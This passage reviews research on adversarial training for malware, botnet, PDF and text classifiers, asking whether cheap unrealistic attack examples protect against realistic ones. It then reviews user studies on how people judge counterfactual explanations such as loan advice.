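Realistic attacks are slow. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed 45.3 seconds to make one altered Windows program with AIMED, an attack that edits the program itself and runs it to check that it still works. The gradient attack PGD took 0.002 seconds to produce an altered list of features. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore tested whether training on unrealistic examples, which are faster to make, would protect a model against realistic attacks.

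For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells important words, as in "pKorly executed comedy", and the realistic one was TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7.3% of TextFooler's. For botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the realistic attack was FENCE, which changes traffic features but updates related ones together so that its examples obey the known rules. None of the examples from PGD, the unrealistic attack, obeyed them.

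The table gives the share of attacked examples that each model classified correctly. For malware, it includes a second low-compute alternative, the evolutionary search MoEvA2, whose outputs satisfied all the listed rules but were not actual programs.

| Task | Attack in the test | No defence | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
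| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware, PGD in training | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |
| Malware, MoEvA2 in training | AIMED | 76.3% | 75.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples gave full protection against the botnet attack, partial protection against the text attack and almost none against the malware attack. Extending the text training from 5 to 20 rounds brought no lasting gain, and neither did increasing the malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000. MoEvA2's failure also shows that obeying a list of feature rules is not enough to make training examples useful. MoEvA2 was also slow, taking 36 seconds per example.

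These categories are less clear-cut than the table suggests. TextFooler counts as realistic here, but Morris and colleagues found that most of its successes disappeared under stricter limits on meaning and grammar. The text results therefore compare a very unrealistic attack with a somewhat unrealistic one. The botnet scores cover only botnet traffic, so a model that flagged everything would also score 100%. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that the models still ranked botnet traffic above normal traffic about as well as before, but this measure doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging traffic, so false alarms may still have increased.

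### Why some unrealistic examples helped

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by how closely the cheap examples resembled the realistic ones. They compared the directions of the two changes to each original, using cosine similarity. They also measured "aggressiveness", which is

distance from the original to the altered example / distance from the original to the nearest real example of the target class

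Only real examples that the model classifies correctly count in the denominator. An aggressiveness of 0.5 means that the attack moved the example by half its distance to the nearest such example.

| Task | Similarity of direction | Aggressiveness, unrealistic attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
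| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The malware results fit this explanation well. The realistic attack moved programs in a different direction and much farther, so the model learned to resist changes that this attack did not make. The standard deviation of 629 printed beside MoEvA2's average of 0.02 is impossibly large for that average and probably belongs to AIMED. If so, a few extreme programs account for much of AIMED's average of 42.26.

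Direction and aggressiveness don't explain why botnet training worked better than text training. Compared with the unrealistic botnet examples, the unrealistic text examples matched their realistic counterparts about as well in direction and much better in aggressiveness, but gave less protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues call PGD and FENCE similarly aggressive because their scores differ by at most 0.41, but on two of the three botnets FENCE moved examples about four times as far. The text directions also come from the model's last hidden layer, where any successful attack has to move towards the other class, so some similarity is inevitable.

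The study gives two further reasons that fit better. TextFooler's examples were spread more widely than the misspelled ones, so the misspellings left some areas uncovered. In the botnet data, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, a count of bytes sent through one port. Training on either attack could therefore make the model rely less on that count.

The examples in the malware comparison also differed in more than realism. The detector was a random forest, which has no gradients, so the researchers made the PGD examples against a separate neural network. Those examples might have helped less even if they had been realistic. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) consider the value of adversarial training for real malware detection poorly understood, partly because research on the factors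 involved is fragmented.

### Fixing a few features

Tong and colleagues found a way to make easily generated examples more useful without producing real files. They tested four PDF malware detectors. Two used a file's structure, meaning which objects it contains and how they connect. The other two, both versions of PDFRate, used its content and details such as its size. The realistic attack, EvadeML, edits actual files and checks that they behave as before.

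The researchers retrained each detector on altered feature lists and, separately, on files altered by EvadeML. They then identified "conserved" features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the file, and repeated the feature-list training with those features fixed. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML failed to disguise.

| Detector | Original | Altered features | Altered features, conserved ones fixed | Real altered files |
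|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost (structure) | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical (content) | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes-no (content) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Ordinary unrealistic training was therefore enough for the content-based detectors but not for the structure-based ones. Holding only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features and 7 of Hidost's 961 fixed closed most or all of the gap. A little knowledge of how files work may have helped more here than a long list of statistical relations would have, because features that distinguish malicious files well are often easy to change. The unrealistic training also made some detectors noticeably worse at catching malware on ordinary files when they were allowed very few false alarms.

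A detector trained on one realistic attack can also fail against another. Detectors trained on EvadeML's files scored 0% in most tests against MalGAN, a neural network that adds features to a malicious record, while detectors trained with conserved features fixed scored 100%. Tong and colleagues treat MalGAN as realistic because someone could add the corresponding objects to a file, but it produced only feature lists, so the success of detectors trained on feature lists is less surprising than it looks. An attack that altered real files to exploit an error in how PDFRate reads them provides better evidence. Against this attack, the numerical version of PDFRate scored about 30% after training on EvadeML and 100% after training on altered features.

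Later work suggests that this kind of transfer can't be expected in general. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares training on PGD, which makes small changes throughout the input, with training on MalGuise, which changes programs while preserving their structure. Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, and training on PGD didn't consistently help against MalGuise. Allowing PGD larger changes during training did not reliably improve the results. The paper concludes that robustness depends on the attack as well as the model.

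### Comparing training methods on tables

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more than 200 models on five tabular datasets. It tested each model with CAA, the attack that combines gradients with evolutionary search and counts only records that obey the rules. The table gives accuracy under attack on three of the datasets, for standard training and for adversarial training.

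| Network design | Phishing addresses | Loans | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9% → 56.7% | 7.9% → 70.3% | 45.9% → 65.1% |
| RLN | 10.8% → 56.2% | 0.0% → 63.0% | 60.9% → 66.6% |
| VIME | 49.5% → 69.8% | 2.4% → 10.4% | 50.3% → 52.1% |
| STG | 58.0% → 90.0% | 53.6% → 12.1% | 50.3% → 45.2% |
| TabNet | 11.0% → 91.8% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 5.3% → 58.4% |

Across all five datasets, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack in 18 of 25 combinations, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in five, although the paper states that it improved accuracy in every case. On the loan data, training failed for two designs. STG's accuracy on unaltered records dropped from 66.4% to 15.6%, and TabNet's from 67.4% to zero.

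Simonetto and colleagues also added synthetic records to the training data. When they combined this with adversarial training, the model trained without synthetic records was best in only 4 of 20 combinations of dataset and model design. The simplest method, Cutmix, was best most often, in seven combinations. It takes two records of the same class and combines half the features of one with half the features of the other. This does not keep a loan's instalment consistent with its amount, so the results are further evidence that training data can help without being realistic. However, some of the synthetic data made models easier to attack.

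### How tests overestimate or underestimate robustness

The standard for a test is stricter than for training data, because its result is supposed to describe the risk from real attackers. Let S be the set of changes that a test permits, and let r(S) be the share of records that no change in S can disguise. Adding more changes to S can only give the attacker more options, so

if S is contained in S', then r(S) ≥ r(S')

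Rules that are too loose make r(S) lower than the true robustness, and rules that are too strict make it higher. An actual search may also miss successful changes, so the measured accuracy is r(S) or higher. A weak search can therefore offset the effect of loose rules or add to the effect of strict ones.

Suppose an attacker could really disguise 50 of 100 malicious records, so the model's true accuracy under attack is 50%. Without any rules, a perfect search disguises 80, and the accuracy appears to be 20%. With overly strict rules, the search disguises only 30, and the accuracy appears to be 70%. If the search without rules returns one answer per record and the tester then discards the impossible answers, perhaps only five remain, and the accuracy appears to be 95%. The same unconstrained search can thus make the model look much weaker or much safer than it is, depending on how the tester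 counts the results.

This helps explain why *TabularBench* reports that ignoring rules overestimates robustness, although a perfect search that ignored them would be expected to underestimate it. Simonetto and colleagues assume that a deployed system would quarantine records that break the rules, so an attack that ignores them achieves little. Among models with standard training, they found no relation between robustness to attacks that follow the rules and robustness to attacks that ignore them. With adversarial training and synthetic data, they found a clear relation for only three of the five model designs. A test without rules is therefore also a poor way to choose between models.

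Obeying the known rules doesn't guarantee a correct estimate of robustness either. Simonetto and colleagues call all their malware models completely robust because they kept 93% to 97% accuracy under CAA, even with standard training. The malware dataset comes from the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, in which about 24% of AIMED's altered programs got past a random forest that had detected the originals. The random forest is a different model, so its failures don't prove that the networks are vulnerable. But CAA had to stay within a fixed L2 distance, while AIMED often moved programs very far in feature space. The benchmark may therefore exclude the changes that matter most.

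Unconstrained tests remain common. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran five attacks on phishing and network data without realistic constraints, which they leave to future work. They acknowledge that packet counts constrain byte counts, so some of the altered records could not come from real traffic. They argue that the problem is smaller for phishing because attackers control most features of their own web pages.

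An attacker who controls a feature still can't give it every value. The study describes its 48 phishing features as having two or three values each, although it also mentions some with a wide range. Its attacks may change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. A yes-no column has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so its value can move by at most 0.15. The test therefore allows only impossible changes to these columns, such as from 0 to 0.15, and excludes the change from 0 to 1, which a real attacker might manage by redesigning the page.

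The study is still useful for comparing attacks. On the phishing data, XGBoost, a popular model made of many decision trees, had an average accuracy of 98% under an attack that estimates gradients and 36% under one that tries random changes. The first attack failed because small changes usually leave a decision tree's output unchanged, which makes the estimated gradient zero. Testing with that attack alone would have made the model look robust. This comparison is valid whether or not the altered records could exist, but the 36% doesn't measure the share of real phishing pages that the model would catch under attack.

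Some evaluations now include attacks on both features and real objects. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android malware detectors with two tracks. In the first, the attack changes up to 100 binary features directly. In the second, it alters the apps themselves, again changing at most 100 features, and entrants may choose which features their detector uses. A detector qualifies for either track only if it raises false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless apps, so it can't win by flagging everything.

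## How people judge counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation has to make sense to people, unlike an input used only to test or train a detector, which can be useful even if it is impossible. Much of the work on keeping explanations close to real data assumes that plausible ones help people more, but for years researchers hardly tested this. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 methods and found that only 21% had been tested on users and only 7% had been compared with another method in a user study. Designers mostly relied on computed scores, often for the same property their method was built to produce. Keane and colleagues warn that a counterfactual can be very close to the original and still make no sense, such as a house with 2.312 rooms when the original has two.

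### Feeding aliens

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested the assumption with an online game in which players had to work out what to feed a pack of ten aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack then grew or shrank. More of plant 2 made the pack grow faster, but only with one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. The other two plants made no difference.

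After every second round, the game showed players their last two choices and a better alternative to each. These alternatives were counterfactuals for a small decision tree that predicted the pack's growth. One group saw the closest counterfactual, while the other saw only counterfactuals that appeared among the tree's training examples, which is how Kuhl and colleagues defined "plausible".

The researchers expected the plausible group to learn more. They recruited 100 people and excluded 26, mostly for signs of inattention, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. Both groups learned, but the closest group ended with larger packs. The difference was significant only in the last two rounds, and the evidence from round 11 is weak. Its p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the groups were really alike) is 0.012, but the researchers appear not to have corrected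 it for comparing the groups in 12 separate rounds. Correcting it would raise it to about 0.14. The difference in round 12 remains significant after the correction.

The closest group learned to feed the aliens better than the plausible group did, but it did no better on any other measure. The groups made their choices equally fast and rated the explanations about equally helpful. When asked which plants mattered, both groups classified about three of the five correctly, and only the plausible group did significantly better than guessing.

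Kuhl and colleagues suggest several reasons. The closest counterfactual resembles the player's own choice, and psychologists have found that people consider an imagined alternative more believable the more it resembles what happened. A near miss may also motivate people to improve, and a long list of changes is harder to take in. The experiment can't separate these effects.

The players also had no prior knowledge of what a normal alien diet looks like, so a typical example would seem no more believable to them than an odd one. A borrower, by contrast, knows that people don't get younger and that salaries rarely double. The game also left out most of what makes advice unrealistic, since players could change any plant without affecting the others.

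The study's data also limit its result. The full dataset contained every combination of plants equally often, and the researchers trained the tree on a sample that covered at most a third of them. The missing combinations were just as realistic as the rest, so restricting explanations to the sample made them more distant without making them more realistic. In loan data, restricting them to real applicants would at least reflect which incomes and debts occur together. The study is good evidence that restricting explanations to training examples can hinder learning, but it provides little evidence about plausibility in data where some combinations of features are more common than others.

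### Choosing between pieces of loan advice

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, used a more familiar setting, a car loan application. They recruited 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Participants imagined applying, submitted details such as their education and position, and were always rejected. They then rated five pieces of advice, each based on one of 4,057 profiles collected beforehand. One piece was among those that changed the fewest features, one was among those with the smallest L1 distance, and three were random. Rules excluded changes such as losing a degree.

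People's willingness to accept the advice did not correlate with its distance. They were most willing to act on it at the smallest distance, but beyond that, distance made no difference. However, applicants were rejected solely because of their income, which the researchers left out of the advice so that participants would consider other features. An applicant could be told to seek a higher position or start using LinkedIn without ever learning the real reason for the rejection. Such advice may be equally unconvincing at any distance.

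People may also differ in how distance matters to them. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, first asked 20 online workers to choose between two ways of getting a refused loan approved. One had the smaller L1 distance, and the other was closer when each feature was weighted by how hard the researchers thought it was to change. The workers chose the option with the smaller L1 distance in about 64% of cases. Some disagreed with the weights, including one who would rather have moved from a private employer to the government than borrowed less.

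In the main study, 41 people made 25 such choices, from which the researchers estimated each person's weights. In a second session, participants preferred the option closest by their own weights over the one closest by plain distance 80.2% of the time. They also had limits on the changes they would accept. One rejected any credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments, and another rejected any income rise above 20% because it would require a new job. Rounding the figures made no difference.

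Choudhury and colleagues picked pairs on which the two measures disagreed, so these percentages don't show how often people prefer the closest option in general. A model that combined personal limits and weights predicted 27 of 32 choices, but the researchers had developed it on the same data. The limits may be the most useful finding, since a lender can ask applicants for theirs and treat them as hard rules. Such testing is still rare, and in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) found no earlier serious benchmark of the formulas that estimate how much effort it takes to follow advice.

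### Which qualities go with satisfaction

In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) present CounterEval, a dataset built to find out what people value in an explanation. It contains 30 counterfactual scenarios, each rated by 206 people for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The scenarios came from existing algorithms, but the researchers altered some to include bad advice, such as changing one's age or lowering one's education level. They also varied the size of the changes, such as a pay rise of €1,000 or €10,000.

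*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski et al., 2025) analyses the ratings of the 196 people who passed the quality checks. It uses linear regression to estimate how much satisfaction rises with each quality when the others stay the same.

| Quality | What people rated | Change in satisfaction per point |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The changes would bring about the outcome | 0.36 |
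| Feasibility | The changes are practical and realistic | 0.36 |
| Completeness | The explanation is sufficient | 0.17 |
| Complexity | From too simple to too complex | 0.08 |
| Consistency | The parts do not contradict one another | 0.07 |
| Fairness | The explanation is unbiased | 0.02 |
| Understandability | The wording is clear | −0.07 |

Together, the seven ratings accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. The five ratings other than trust and feasibility still accounted for 58%, because people who liked an explanation tended to rate it highly on nearly everything. That overlap also makes the small negative figure for understandability hard to interpret.

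The strong results for trust and feasibility are partly due to the wording. The statement for satisfaction was "This scenario effectively explains how to reach a different outcome", which is close to asking whether the advice would work. People who wanted to understand or contest a decision might have judged the same explanations differently. The wording can also be a poor fit for other kinds of data. For example, Wang and colleagues used a similar feasibility question for edited news articles, which asked readers whether the changes were practical and actionable.

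Feasibility may matter mainly as a minimum requirement. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reviews research in which people were more likely to accept a decision if the advice seemed reasonable. In that research, the ease of acting on the advice mattered only at low levels. This fits the personal limits in the loan study.

How feasible people find advice also depends on their initial reaction to the decision. In another car-loan experiment, with 534 people, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima found that participants who had rejected the decision before seeing any advice considered the advice less reasonable and less feasible. Some changed their minds when the advice explained the lender's criteria or offered a plan they could realistically carry out.

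### Comparing computed scores with ratings

Ratings of feasibility can't replace user studies, because collecting them requires users. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, therefore tested whether scores that a computer can calculate agree with people's judgements. They used three models, which classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, people by level of obesity, and patients by whether they had heart disease. From the counterfactuals that one prototype-based method produced, they selected 85 that changed the model's answer. A total of 167 people rated 12 each for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into one quality score. They compared it with seven metrics:

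- the number of changed features
- the L1 distance from the original
- the average distance to the five nearest training records
- how unrelated the changed features are to one another
- how confidently two separately trained models assign the desired class
- the "trust score", which divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the desired one
- how much of the importance of the model's top five features belongs to features that changed

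Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with quality. The correlation was 0.307, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in quality. The other six correlations, including those for closeness to the original and to real records, were all below 0.1 in absolute value.

The results also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, several metrics, including both distances, correlated negatively with some of the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, three metrics correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52), and for heart disease no correlation was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. But participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the paper does not mention reversing it. If the researchers analysed the answers as given, the preferences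 were the opposite of what they conclude, and a high trust score went with worse ratings. The correlations are weak overall whether or not the scale was reversed.

Combining metrics did not reliably improve predictions. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model and tested them on explanations held back from training. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. R² averaged −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five. In one of the better cases, a random forest predicting satisfaction with explanations about heart disease reached 0.33 with three metrics and did worse with more. That score was the best of many combinations tried on only 25 explanations, so luck probably contributed.

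With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. The explanations also varied little in quality. Their average scores had a standard deviation of 0.22 on the four-point scale, whereas average satisfaction in CounterEval ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 out of 6. Computed scores might therefore separate absurd advice from sensible advice but fail to rank explanations that are all fairly good, as researchers need to do when they compare two competent methods.

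### Counterfactuals made by people

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) had 42 computer science students make counterfactuals themselves, using a digital pen and eraser on 50 handwritten digits that a network had misread. They told the students how the network had mislabelled each digit, for example a 5 as a 3, and asked them to change the picture so that the network would get it right. In a pilot, five people did the same with 30 doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

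The researchers compared the average human edit of each picture with the results of four algorithms: the Wachter method; CEM and VLK, which use an autoencoder to stay near the data; and REVISE, which searches a generative model's latent codes. People changed the digits more than Wachter, CEM and VLK did. Half the students were told to make the smallest possible changes, and their edits were smaller than the other students' but still larger than those of the three algorithms. The human edits were also more meaningful. When the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the algorithms that found an answer altered a few pixels.

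The table gives two scores for the digits. The first is the network's average confidence in the corrected label when random parts of the network are switched off. The second is a density score based on the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data are around a picture with how crowded they are around its neighbours. For both scores, a higher value should mean a more typical picture.

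| Source | Network's confidence | Density score |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter method | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The scores conflict. By density, REVISE's pictures were far more typical than those drawn by people. REVISE also came closest to people in how much it changed the digits, so comparing the algorithms with people by distance alone would have favored it, even though the network classified its pictures with the least confidence.

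Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals close to a typical example of the new class. However, the students drew pictures rather than choosing between finished ones. The described procedure also doesn't include telling them whether an edit had worked, so drawing an unmistakable 5 was the safest strategy. Averaging the drawings can't have exaggerated the size of the edits, because the size of the average edit is never larger than the average size of the individual edits. But averaging may have made the result look more typical than any single drawing.

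The students' use of typical examples is consistent with the results of the alien game, because people already know what a 5 looks like but not what aliens eat. Drawing a correction is also a different task from learning a hidden rule, so we can't tell from these two studies when people benefit from typical examples.

### Whether people can follow the advice

Closeness, density and rule-keeping can all be computed, but no study described here shows that any of them is an adequate substitute for people's judgements of what is believable or useful. Closeness helped in the game, but in the car-loan study it had little relation to what people accepted. Density matched people's ratings no better. Rule-keeping has the least direct evidence, because none of these studies compared the number of broken rules with people's judgements. People dislike advice they consider infeasible, but a program's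 rules may not match their view of what is feasible.

Language models could make user studies cheaper. Domnich and colleagues trained some to sort CounterEval's ratings into three levels, with up to 85% accuracy. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 models as stand-ins for participants in five earlier studies and found that the models tended to rank types of explanation in the same order as people. Kenny and colleagues expect this to work best when the types differ clearly, such as a counterfactual and no explanation at all. Comparing two counterfactuals that differ only in plausibility is harder, because a small difference in the model's errors could reverse their order.

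Another good objection to judging realism by ratings is that an explanation can satisfy people without helping them. Kenny and colleagues value advice by multiplying, for each person, whether they follow it (1 or 0) by how much they benefit if they do. Suppose a loan is worth €1,000 to each of 100 refused applicants. If 60 follow appealing advice that works for one in ten of them, the total benefit is €6,000. If 30 follow less appealing advice that works for nine in ten, the total is €27,000.

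Realism can affect both factors. Nobody can follow advice to become younger, and a raise that looks achievable may not secure the loan if the recommendation leaves out the raise's side effects. Applicants can't be expected to notice every such fault. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed a program's simulated insulin advice even when the advice was wrong. In the loan studies, people imagined an application and said what they would accept or do. The studies did not measure whether anyone followed the advice or whether it worked.
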